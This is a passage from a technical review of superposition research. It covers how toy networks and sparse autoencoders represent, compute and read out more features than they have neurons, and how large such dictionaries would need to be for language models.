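Because the channels overlap, two inputs from different pairs also produce some signal. For example, inputs 3 and 4 both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4. The network partly cancels such signals with neurons that have negative output weights. The two inputs of a pair tend to have weights of opposite sign on these neurons, so a true pair has little effect, but inputs from different pairs can turn the neurons on and lower the output. The channels in Adler and Shavit's design have no such neurons.

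To recover the formula from the trained network, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights correlated best with its own. When the network had enough training examples to learn the formula well, this method recovered nearly every pair in the formula.

The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own, but the ANDs still shared neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that training is more likely to reach a solution with overlapping channels because there are many more such solutions than ones without overlap.

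### More ANDs than the channels can hold

A second set of experiments increased the number of ANDs until the networks failed. Each network had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. The formula was an OR of 2 to 64 clauses, and each clause was an AND of four inputs. The false examples were hard ones, with three of a clause's four inputs on.

With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had a channel of about 14 neurons, counting those with a positive output weight and positive weights for all four inputs. Random signs would give about two. Channels shrank as the number of clauses grew. At all three widths, errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons, which was also when the average channel fell below 1.5 to 2 neurons. The networks seemed to have no other method to use when channels became this small.

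Adler and colleagues explain this by counting the available positive weights. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and each of those has about 16 positive input weights, enough for four separate clauses. A layer of n neurons therefore has room for about 2n channel positions, or two per clause if there are n clauses.

The estimate matches the point where errors begin, but it isn't a strict limit, because clauses can share positive weights. For 128 neurons and 64 clauses, it gives four neurons per channel, about the same as random signs would give. The trained networks had nearly 1.7 times as many as random signs would give.

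These experiments are good evidence that training finds output channels, but weak evidence that it finds codes for more ANDs than neurons. Adler and colleagues say that the networks with four-input clauses don't really achieve superposition. They report that networks can handle many more clauses when each has only two inputs. The task is also easier than the one in the theory, because the output only has to show whether any clause is true, not which one.

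In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, the channels grew quickly during the first pass through the data and hardly changed after the second. The error was still around 55% when the channels had settled, and it disappeared only later, as the neurons with negative output weights took on their final pattern.

### A disputed case: 100 functions on 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 hidden ReLU neurons and had to output the ReLU of each of 100 features, which were usually zero and otherwise took values between −1 and 1. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution is to compute 50 of them exactly and ignore the rest.

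That solution has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. An ignored feature causes no error when it is negative, because the correct output is then zero. When it is positive, the squared error averages 1/3. The average over both cases is 1/6, and only half the features are ignored, which halves the loss to 1/12. The trained network achieved a lower loss on sparse inputs.

Braun and colleagues had built the network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and named it "compressed computation" to keep the two separate.

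Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stored its features as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection added the layer's input to its output. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading a feature back out also picked up a little of the others. The neurons had to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

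ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is the list of feature values and M is a matrix made up of the overlaps with their signs reversed. The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs, and nobody had meant it to be part of the task.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term went back to 0.0833 as soon as training continued without it. A random matrix worked about as well as the original one, and the advantage grew with the size of its entries up to about 0.03, which is the typical overlap in the original network.

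The mixing term probably helps because it makes some combinations of inputs count for more in the target than others. The network can then use its 50 neurons for the most important combinations and lose relatively little on the rest. In the trained networks, the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that the target weighted most heavily. This explanation is incomplete, because a hand-built solution derived from M beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence that it didn't come from sharing neurons among the 100 functions.

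### A different loss and a binary code

Even with the mixing term removed, training produced a network that ignored half the features. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also changed the loss, training the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average squared error. Each feature was nonzero on 2% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies.

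The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by the mean error measures how evenly a network represents its features. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. Under squared error it was 0.999. Under the fourth power it was about 0.03, which means the errors were almost equal across all 100 features. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar results, and the ratio barely changed across ten random starts.

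The weights from features to neurons clustered around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is 1, its codeword neurons each output about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, so their ReLUs output zero. When the feature is −1, the codeword neurons output zero and the others output only about 0.02. Each codeword neuron computes a copy of the feature's ReLU, and the output weights combine the copies.

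Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed with a transplant test that the choice of neurons identifies the feature. They took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every such pair, the strongest output was then the second feature's.

They also tried to describe the network with as few numbers as possible. They kept only the list of which neurons belong to which codeword, and replaced the 5,000 input weights with two values, one for neurons in the codeword and one for the rest. For the output weights, they used the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes closest to undoing them, multiplied by a scale factor. With these three numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Handling half the features and ignoring the rest gives 28 times the trained network's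 loss.

The same three-number recipe works with codewords that didn't come from training:

| Source of the codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random, five neurons each | 1.90 |
| Random, every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal use and reduced overlaps | 1.12 |
| The trained network | 1.13 |

Any code that uses the neurons evenly and keeps the overlaps small therefore does about as well as the one that training found. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences among the individual weights. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, but this explains only about two-thirds of the variation.

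Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the network seems to be an example of the sparse binary codes that Hänni and colleagues used to compute ANDs. This is only an analogy so far, because the proofs by Hänni and colleagues cover on/off features, while this network's features are graded. Each of its outputs also depends on a single input, so it never has to combine features. The network that learned a Bloom filter also learned binary codewords, on a task that required it to identify the active features and discard their strengths.

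### Why squared error drops half the features

One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the total for the single error is a hundred times as large as the total for the hundred small ones. A network with too few neurons can make errors in much the same two ways. It can fail completely on some features, or it can let every feature leak slightly into many outputs.

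The network's outputs can be arranged in a matrix whose columns each give the 100 outputs when a single feature is active with value 1. A perfect network would produce the identity matrix. But the outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between its entries and those of the identity add up to at least 100 − 50 = 50, which is the total for a network that ignores 50 features.

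The network has no biases, so the same holds for any positive value. For negative values, the network that ignores 50 features makes no errors. Therefore, no shared code can achieve a lower squared error than this network when one feature is active at a time. This explains why the advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing term. Some shared codes can match its error on positive values by returning every feature at half strength, but interference between several active features presumably makes them worse on other inputs.

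Now suppose the network treats all features alike and returns an active one at a fraction g of its true strength. By the floor on average interference, the squares of its leaks into the other 99 outputs must add up to at least g². The fourth powers of the leaks have the smallest possible sum when the leaks are all equal, at g/√99 each. Including the error in the feature's own output, the total is then

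(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99.

This has a minimum of 0.0056, at g = 0.82. Ignoring half the features gives an average of 0.5, nearly 90 times as much. The same calculation favours sharing for every power above 2, which agrees with the experiments.

The trained network returned its features at about 0.81 of their true strength, very close to this estimate. It beat the baseline by a factor of 28, less than the factor of 90 the calculation allows, presumably because short binary codewords can't make all the leaks equal and several features are often active together.

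The shared code has a squared error of (1 − g)² + g², or about 0.71 at g = 0.82, which is worse than the 0.5 from ignoring half the features. When Borobia and colleagues repeated the experiment, the networks trained on the fourth power had 1.43 times the squared error of those trained on squared error, almost exactly the ratio of 0.71 to 0.5. So whether 50 neurons can usefully compute these 100 functions depends on the kind of error that matters. The shared code is still the better solution if every output must be roughly right.

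The argument also assumes a linear output. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did share neurons among features when trained with squared error, but they applied a final ReLU, which can remove small interference. With a ReLU output, the rank of the weights no longer limits accuracy in the same way.

### The two losses at other widths

Borobia and colleagues compared the losses in 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons. Most had twice as many features as neurons. They measured the smallest number of active on/off features at which some feature could not be read from the neurons' inputs with any weighted sum and threshold. The table gives this number.

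| Neurons | Fourth power | Squared error | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

The gap between the losses persists at every width. Training on squared error gives some features such small input weights that combinations of other features can imitate them, so the code fails as soon as two features are active. Even with the best linear readout, that code's average squared interference is 19 to 32 times the theoretical floor. The codes trained on the fourth power are within 0.1% of the floor, though the untrained random codes are already within 2%.

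For 50 neurons and 100 features, the trained code guarantees correct reading with up to four active features, and a hand-built disjunct code can do the same. A classical design arranges 45 points in 99 blocks of five so that any two blocks share at most one point. Treating points as neurons and blocks as codewords gives 99 codewords, and the other five neurons can form the hundredth. Any four codewords then leave at least one of another codeword's five neurons uncovered. This compares only the worst case, which training doesn't directly optimise.

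The trained limit is 42% higher than the random code's with 50 neurons, but only 18% higher with 400. The absolute difference peaks at 200 neurons. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, so the largest ones may have needed more. Neither limit grows faster than about the square root of the width, which is roughly what one would expect if a worst-case guarantee for k active features requires nearly k² neurons.

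The limit falls as the number of features per neuron increases. Going from two to four features per neuron lowered it from 6.02 to 4.31 with 100 neurons and from 8.04 to 5.62 with 200.

### From toy tasks to language

None of these networks trained on text, and several of the conditions that shaped their codes may not hold in a language model.

The loss is the most obvious difference. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It therefore penalises complete failures heavily, as the fourth-power loss does. But this loss applies only to the final output. Inner layers have no target value for each feature, and it isn't known which of the two solutions, if either, next-token training favours there.

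The toy features were also independent, equally common and equally important. In text, some features are far rarer than others, and a model might leave out the rarest and share neurons among the rest. Related features tend to occur together, so the even codes that worked best on the toy task might work poorly on text.

There is little evidence about larger or deeper networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features and found that it also spread its error evenly, but they didn't check whether it used binary codewords. Their network had only two features per neuron, while the largest savings in the theory require many more. They also leave open whether networks with several layers would learn such codes or develop anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

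They plan to test interpretability methods on their small network because its mechanism is now mostly known. These include the kind of weight-splitting method for which Braun and colleagues devised the original task.

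## What a sparse dictionary can read from activations

Researchers chose the toy networks' features in advance, but they have to estimate a language model's features, usually by training a sparse autoencoder on activation vectors collected while the model processes text.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

Each entry i in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ, and all entries share an offset b. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes

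uᵢ = ⟨eᵢ, x − b⟩ + cᵢ

for every entry, then sets most of these values to zero. The ReLU version removes the negative ones, and the top-k version keeps only the k largest. The values that remain are the strengths hᵢ. The decoder uses them to rebuild the activation vector as b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ and so on.

Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimize the average squared difference between x and its reconstruction. The ReLU version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, because nothing else would keep the number of active entries low. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. If training goes well, each entry represents one of the network's features, with dᵢ as its codeword.

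The encoder therefore reads each feature with one fixed weighted sum. In the ReLU version, an entry is active exactly when the dot product of eᵢ and x − b exceeds −cᵢ. The lower bound of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng covers this kind of readout. Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limits as other linear readouts: reading every combination of k features requires a width of nearly k², and reading typical combinations requires a width of order k log m.

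Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, 100 of them active. Without constant factors, the formula for sparse optimisation gives about 920 neurons and the worst-case formula for linear readouts gives about 20,000. A common width for language models, 4,096, lies between these two figures. With its constants included, the typical-case formula guarantees errors below 1/2 for only about 26 active features on 4,096 neurons.

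The lower bound doesn't cover the top-k version, where an entry's cutoff depends on how strongly the other entries respond. But the same inputs still cause errors. In the earlier example with 3,060 neurons, an inactive feature had a readout of about 1.6 when the 20 features closest to it were active. Those 20 would have readouts of only about 1.1 each, so a top-20 step would select the inactive feature and drop an active one.

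The formula is also somewhat pessimistic for typical inputs. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 random directions on 2,048 neurons, and 50 features are active at full strength. A threshold of 1/2 gives about 22 false positives, while a threshold of 0.64 gives about one error in total, counting both false positives and missed features. An autoencoder can learn such a threshold through its biases, and a step that keeps only the 50 largest readouts sets one automatically. Neither helps much when strengths vary widely, because a weak feature can have a smaller readout than the interference from strong ones.

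### Interference in released dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues measured how far the average squared interference of learned codes lies above the floor, treating the columns of each of 40 matrices as codewords. Of these matrices, 24 are decoders of sparse autoencoders: 11 for Qwen models, three for Pythia-160m and ten for SmolLM2-135M. The other 16 are ordinary weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M, each of which turns the outputs of 4,608 neurons into a vector with 1,024 entries. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes all 40 as sparse autoencoder decoders.

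The measurement uses each codeword's leverage ℓ, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the other codewords can easily reproduce that codeword. If a probe picks up its own feature at strength 1, the squared interference from all the other features adds up to at least 1/ℓ − 1. The three codewords on two neurons each have a leverage of 2/3, so this minimum is 1/2, which matches the sum of two squared overlaps of 0.5. The leverages of a code always add up to n, so the total interference is smallest when they are all equal, and the code reaches the floor only in that case.

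All 40 learned matrices were clearly above the floor, by 0.55% to 20%, while random codes of the same shapes are almost exactly at it. The lowest and highest values both came from autoencoder decoders. Even 20% is modest, since it makes the typical interference only about 10% larger. The layer mattered more than the size of the dictionary. For one layer of Pythia-160m, dictionaries with about 4,000, 33,000 and 66,000 entries were all about 7% above the floor.

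The average says little about the features with the lowest leverage, which are the easiest to imitate. The most economical way to write such a codeword as a weighted sum of the others uses weights whose squares add up to ℓ/(1 − ℓ). Their absolute values then add up to at most

√((m − 1)ℓ/(1 − ℓ)).

If ℓ is at most 1/2 and the number of active on/off features can exceed this figure by one, some mixture of inputs without the feature has the same average activation vector as some mixture of inputs with it, so no weighted sum and threshold can classify all of these inputs correctly. For a code with equal leverages and many more features than neurons, this happens at slightly more than √n active features, or about 48 for 32,768 features on 2,048 neurons.

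By this test, some feature in each of the 40 matrices becomes unreadable in the worst case once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. That is 4 to 40 fewer than for a random code of the same shape. The test can prove failure but not safety, so Borobia and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the random code as still safe at that point. The released dictionaries run with 50 or 64 active entries, and at those numbers a random code fails the test too, except at the largest width of 4,096. The comparison is better evidence that learned dictionaries are uneven than that random ones would be reliable.

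In the one pair of models compared, uneven leverage came mostly from what the trained model had learned, rather than from fitting an autoencoder. EleutherAI, a research group, had released two sets of dictionaries made with the same recipe and data. One set describes ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, and the other describes the same layers of a copy that still has its random starting weights. The trained model's dictionaries were 1% to 13.5% above the floor, compared with 0.4% to 0.65% for the random copy's.

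Borobia and colleagues computed everything from the matrices alone, without activations. A dictionary may contain dead entries, which never become active but change the leverage of the other entries without affecting what the autoencoder does. The failure test concerns the worst input for a single feature. The researchers also did not check whether uneven leverage makes a dictionary worse for uses such as reconstructing activations or steering a model.

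### Unfamiliar combinations

If a combination never occurs, it doesn't matter that a dictionary would misread it. Interference should therefore do the most harm when combinations missing from the training data turn up later.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with made-up features with known codewords and values between 0 and 1. They left certain combinations of features out of the training data and tested only on those. With three features, for example, the training data might contain A with B and B with C, and the test data A with C. Each method estimated the features' strengths, and a simple classifier used the estimates to decide whether A was above 0.5. Because A always comes with B in training, the classifier can do well there by partly tracking B, but it then fails when A appears with C.

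With the true codewords, sparse optimisation let the classifier get about 97% of new combinations right at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information. A classical dictionary-learning method, which had to find the codewords itself, reached 92% with up to 500 features. A classifier trained directly on the activations reached 83%, and sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on that.

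The autoencoders did not catch up with the classical method, even with more training data. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 neurons, the classical method's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true values when data was scarce and about 0.98 with 1,000 examples. Linear readouts should fail in this setting, because by the typical-case formula they would need about 790 neurons, far more than one per feature.

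In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in models' errors. They score a combination of concepts by the angles between the concepts' directions. They add up each direction's absolute cosines with all the others, then divide the largest total by the number of directions. If the cosines are 0.6 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C, then A has the largest total, 0.8, and the score is 0.27. The score can be computed without running the model on the combination, because each direction comes from inputs that contain one of the concepts.

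The first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". Lu and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 examples that covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. Accuracy was lowest on the highest-scoring commands and rose almost steadily as the set grew to include lower-scoring ones. For every model, the scores identified errors better than a random ranking would. The angles also predicted large language models' errors on two-step questions and on recalling facts in different languages. For the recall test, Lu and colleagues checked whether the direction for a fact, taken from an English phrase, lay close to the main directions of the other language.

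Interference isn't the only possible cause of this correlation. Concepts with similar directions often have similar meanings, which could itself make them harder to combine. The directions are also averages of activations or main directions of variation, so they may not match the features the model uses.

### When overlap helps

Interference can sometimes help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the usual account relies too much on features that occur independently. They studied networks that use superposition to store which words occur in passages of internet text. Words that often occur together can get similar directions, so each strengthens the other's readout. This arrangement was more common when training penalised large weights. It produced clusters of related words and circular patterns, both of which researchers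 have also seen in language models.

Suppose the codewords for "Christmas" and "December" have a dot product of 0.5. When both features are on, each has a readout of 1.5. When only "December" is on, "Christmas" has a readout of 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 gives the correct answer in both cases, but the margin against other interference is 0.75 when the two occur together and only 0.25 when one occurs alone. With codewords at right angles and a threshold of 0.5, the margin would be 0.5 in every case. Overlap therefore makes the readout more reliable for the common combination, at the expense of the rare one. Vompa uses "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination such a code might handle badly.

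This could reconcile the two sets of findings. A code adapted to the usual combinations of features would do well on ordinary text and poorly on the tests above, which were designed to break those combinations. The interference floor counts every pair of features equally, but Borobia and colleagues show that the average error on real inputs depends on how often pairs are active together. Part of the excess they measured in the released dictionaries may therefore come from useful clusters of related features, though they couldn't check this without activations.

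However, correlation can make features harder to recover. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features sometimes merged into one, and a dictionary can't separate features that the network has merged.

### Encoders that take several steps

The limits on linear readouts come from reading every feature in one pass, so an obvious remedy is to use several passes. Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, finds the codeword whose dot product with the activation vector is largest, subtracts that codeword's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

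For example, two neurons could hold three codewords: (1, 0) for A, (0.6, 0.8) for B and (0.8, −0.6) for C. If A is on at strength 3 and B at strength 0.5, the activation vector is (3.3, 0.4).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products at first | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| After subtracting A | 0 | 0.32 | −0.24 |

Reading all three at once and keeping the top two would select A and C. Matching pursuit selects A first and subtracts its contribution. B's reading is then clearly larger than C's, so it selects B next. The estimated strengths, 3.3 and 0.32, are still somewhat wrong.

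Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built this procedure into a sparse autoencoder to recover features that form a hierarchy, with little interference between levels but some overlap within a level. Each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the codeword just chosen and reduces its squared length by the square of the dot product. Further steps therefore can't make the reconstruction worse, a guarantee that other sparse autoencoders lack. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) confirmed this on activations from the image model DINOv2, where the error kept falling with more steps.

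Matching pursuit needs roughly one step per active feature, so the user has to know how many there are. Vompa proposes an alternative, IHT-SAE, that adjusts all the strengths together. It starts from the output of a top-k autoencoder, subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, and takes the dot product of the remainder with every decoder vector. It then adds a fraction of these corrections to the strengths and keeps only the k largest. The number of times it repeats this round doesn't depend on k.

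Vompa compared the methods on one layer of the image model CLIP and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. Every dictionary had four entries per neuron, and at most 32 entries were active at once. The added loss is how much worse the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
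|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, top 32 | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four rounds of IHT-SAE were enough to halve the added loss. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds made almost no difference and 16 increased the added loss, while matching pursuit cut it by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few entries in the language model that are far stronger than the rest. Matching pursuit removes them first, before they can distort the readings of the weaker ones. The variance explained hardly differs between the methods on Qwen3-4B, presumably because those few entries account for nearly all of it.

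The best results in the table took roughly 17 times as much computation per activation vector as a single pass through the one-pass autoencoder. Each round of IHT-SAE takes about as much computation as one such pass, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take the same amount as 16 rounds.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues went further and solved a new optimisation problem for every input, using a dictionary from the classical method. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used the resulting strengths averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a top-k autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, the margin over both was under 0.2 percentage points. None of these tasks keeps particular combinations of features out of the training data, so the results don't show whether the method handles new combinations better.

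These comparisons retrain the dictionary along with the encoder, so they can't show which of the two made the difference. To separate them, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the decoder vectors of a trained autoencoder and replaced its encoder with sparse optimisation in their experiments with made-up features. Recovery barely improved, because the decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. One-pass reading may still reduce accuracy when the decoder vectors are right, but in these experiments the wrong vectors were the bigger problem.

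### Finding the codewords

Reading features with known codewords and finding unknown codewords are separate problems, and guarantees for the first don't carry over to the second.

Recovering the strengths with known codewords requires that no two sets of strengths with at most k nonzero values produce the same activation vector. Two such sets differ in at most 2k values, so it is enough that no weighted sum of 2k or fewer codewords is zero unless all the weights are zero. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every such sum to have roughly the length it would have if the codewords were perpendicular. If this holds tightly enough, sparse optimisation finds the right strengths even with a little noise. Random codewords very probably satisfy the property when the layer has on the order of k log(m/k) neurons.

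When the codewords are unknown, sparsity is also needed to identify them. Without it, mixing the features together and adjusting the codewords to compensate would give a different dictionary that explains the activations equally well. Even with sparsity, the data can't determine the order of the entries or the scale of their strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite proofs by Hillar and Sommer and by Gribonval and colleagues that the codewords are otherwise unique if the data are sparse enough and contain sufficiently varied combinations of features.

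Seeing features in varied combinations helps determine their directions. Suppose only A and B are active on some inputs, and their strengths vary freely. The activation vectors then fill a plane, and any two different directions in that plane describe them equally well. Inputs with B and C fill a second plane. In a space of three or more dimensions, the two planes generally meet in a single line, which is the direction of B. The direction of A remains undetermined until A also occurs alone or with something other than B. A combination missing from the training data can therefore leave a codeword uncertain as well as making it harder to read.

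These theorems also assume that the activations are sparse sums of codewords. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) try to justify this assumption with a result from identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents those variables up to a linear map. Sparse coding can then undo the map, and researchers can test whether the results make sense to people. The theorem requires the network to reach the best possible solution and to lose no information about the variables. When there are more variables than neurons, a linear map can preserve that information only for sparse inputs.

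An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), also tested whether an image model adds up its features. The activation vector for a picture of an elephant plus the one for a picture of a pink ball resembled the vector for a picture of both. This held across ten such examples, but not when the pixels were added instead. The same paper describes a 2015 study in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a list. They succeeded 57% of the time when the lists came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes of those vectors. So sparse codes can be easier to interpret, but that doesn't establish that the network uses their directions.

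A unique solution also helps only if training finds it. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 5,000 features, the classical method's directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, although the true codewords still allowed nearly perfect reading. A real model has no true codewords to compare with, and the usual scores are a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

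## How many features a layer may compute, and whether a found feature is used

A complete dictionary would have one entry for every feature that a layer holds. Storage hardly limits that number, because the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. But a network has to compute most of its features, and its weights must specify how. By Adler and Shavit's bit count, a square layer of 4,096 neurons with 16-bit weights can produce at most about 12 million ANDs in an arbitrary order.

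A transformer can exceed this figure because it has more weights. A layer of width n typically has about 12n² weights, or 201 million at a width of 4,096. The same calculation allows about 126 million ANDs per layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers can still read features from earlier ones. After 32 layers, the stream could hold up to about 4 billion computed features.

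Each entry in a dictionary of that size would need an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both with 4,096 numbers. The dictionary would have 33 trillion parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the model has. A complete dictionary is therefore practical only if the model computes far fewer features than its weights allow.

### Parameter count as an estimate of feature count

Adler and Shavit say their results establish that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of the number of features it computes. In the example above, 6.4 billion weights allow 4 billion ANDs, or 0.63 per weight. Their lower bound and construction together determine, up to logarithmic factors, the size needed for a network designed to compute an arbitrary list of ANDs. These results don't show that a trained model of that size computes that many features.

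For the estimate to hold in a real model, training would have to fill nearly all of the model's capacity. The features would also have to be about as simple as ANDs. Specifying just the inputs of a feature that depends on 50 of a million others takes about 780 bits, so the limit for such features would be about 4 million per layer instead of 126 million. Each weight would have to hold close to 16 bits of useful information, because at 4 bits the limit for ANDs is about 34 million per layer. The features would also have to be unrelated, because a model could compute more features than it has parameters if many of them followed a common rule.

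Adler and Shavit don't test these conditions on a language model. Without them, the parameter count is only a rough upper limit on the number of arbitrary features.

### Dictionary sizes and unexplained error

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 12 million of the entries were ever active. The researchers doubted that the list of features was complete, writing, "We think it's quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short." Two orders of magnitude would mean over a billion features.

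The largest dictionaries in the September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still date from 2024. The table combines the survey's figures with one for GPT-4 that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

| Model | Entries | What the dictionary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one layer (2024) | 16 million | With the reconstruction in place, the model does only as well as it did after 10% of its training |
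| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer (2024) | 34 million, about 12 million live | Up to 35% of the variance in activations |
| An 18-layer Anthropic model, all layers (2025) | 10 million | 39% of the influence along paths from input to output |

The last column uses three different measures, so the rows can't be ranked. Research in 2026 has mostly used much smaller dictionaries, with tens of thousands of entries per layer. Larger models need more entries to reach the same error with the same number active, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025).

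Adding entries may not remove the error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of D entries as

0.186 + 2.708 / D^0.317.

This gives 22% for a million entries and 19% for a billion. The constant comes from extrapolating a curve, so it may not be a true floor, but other evidence suggests that some of the error is hard to remove. Gao and colleagues, who trained the GPT-4 dictionary, found that the error on random Gaussian data hardly fell as they added entries. If activations contain a similar unstructured part, a larger dictionary won't help much with it. Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries tend to do badly on the same passages as small ones.

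Counting entries is also a poor way to count features. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a collection of over 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, warned that many entries probably overlap, so 30 million entries would not show that there are 30 million features.

### Conjunctions that nobody uses

A dictionary can also include features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that even wide random layers make every pairwise AND readable, and they warn that probes (readouts that researchers train for a chosen property) and sparse autoencoders may find such unused features. If a researcher finds a direction that shows when a text is in French and mentions a dog, that is therefore not enough evidence that the network computes this combination for some purpose.

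Reading every AND reliably requires a very wide random layer, but reading the AND of one pair better than chance takes far fewer neurons. With 20 active features and 4,096 random neurons, the readout used in the proof distinguishes true from false cases of one AND about 73% of the time, according to a normal approximation, though a trained probe could do better.

The number of possible conjunctions rises very quickly with their size:

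| One million features, 20 active | Possible | True on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 1 million | 20 |
| ANDs of two | 500 billion | 190 |
| ANDs of three | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,140 |
| XORs of two | 500 billion | about 20 million |

If just one pair in 42,000 had its own dictionary entry, there would be 12 million of these entries. XORs (true when exactly one of two features is on) are a clearer case, because no sparse list could include many of them. Yet Marks found in 2024 that probes could read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect like the one in random layers.

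An autoencoder can compute an AND that the layer doesn't contain. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular codewords of length 1, and the activation vector is their sum when both are on. An encoder entry that adds the two readouts and has a bias of −1 is active only when both features are on. The autoencoder's ReLU then computes the AND, and the network may have no neuron that responds to the combination.

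### One feature, several entries

Training favours such entries because they lower the sparsity penalty. When A and B are both on, separate entries for them have a total strength of 2, while a single entry halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength √2, or about 1.41. If objects come in ten colours and ten shapes, 20 entries are enough to describe them, but 100 entries, one for each colour-shape pair, give a sparser description. Adding ten sizes would raise these numbers to 30 and 1,000.

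The same incentive can split a single feature into several entries. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best two-entry dictionary. A larger dictionary can therefore score better without capturing any new features.

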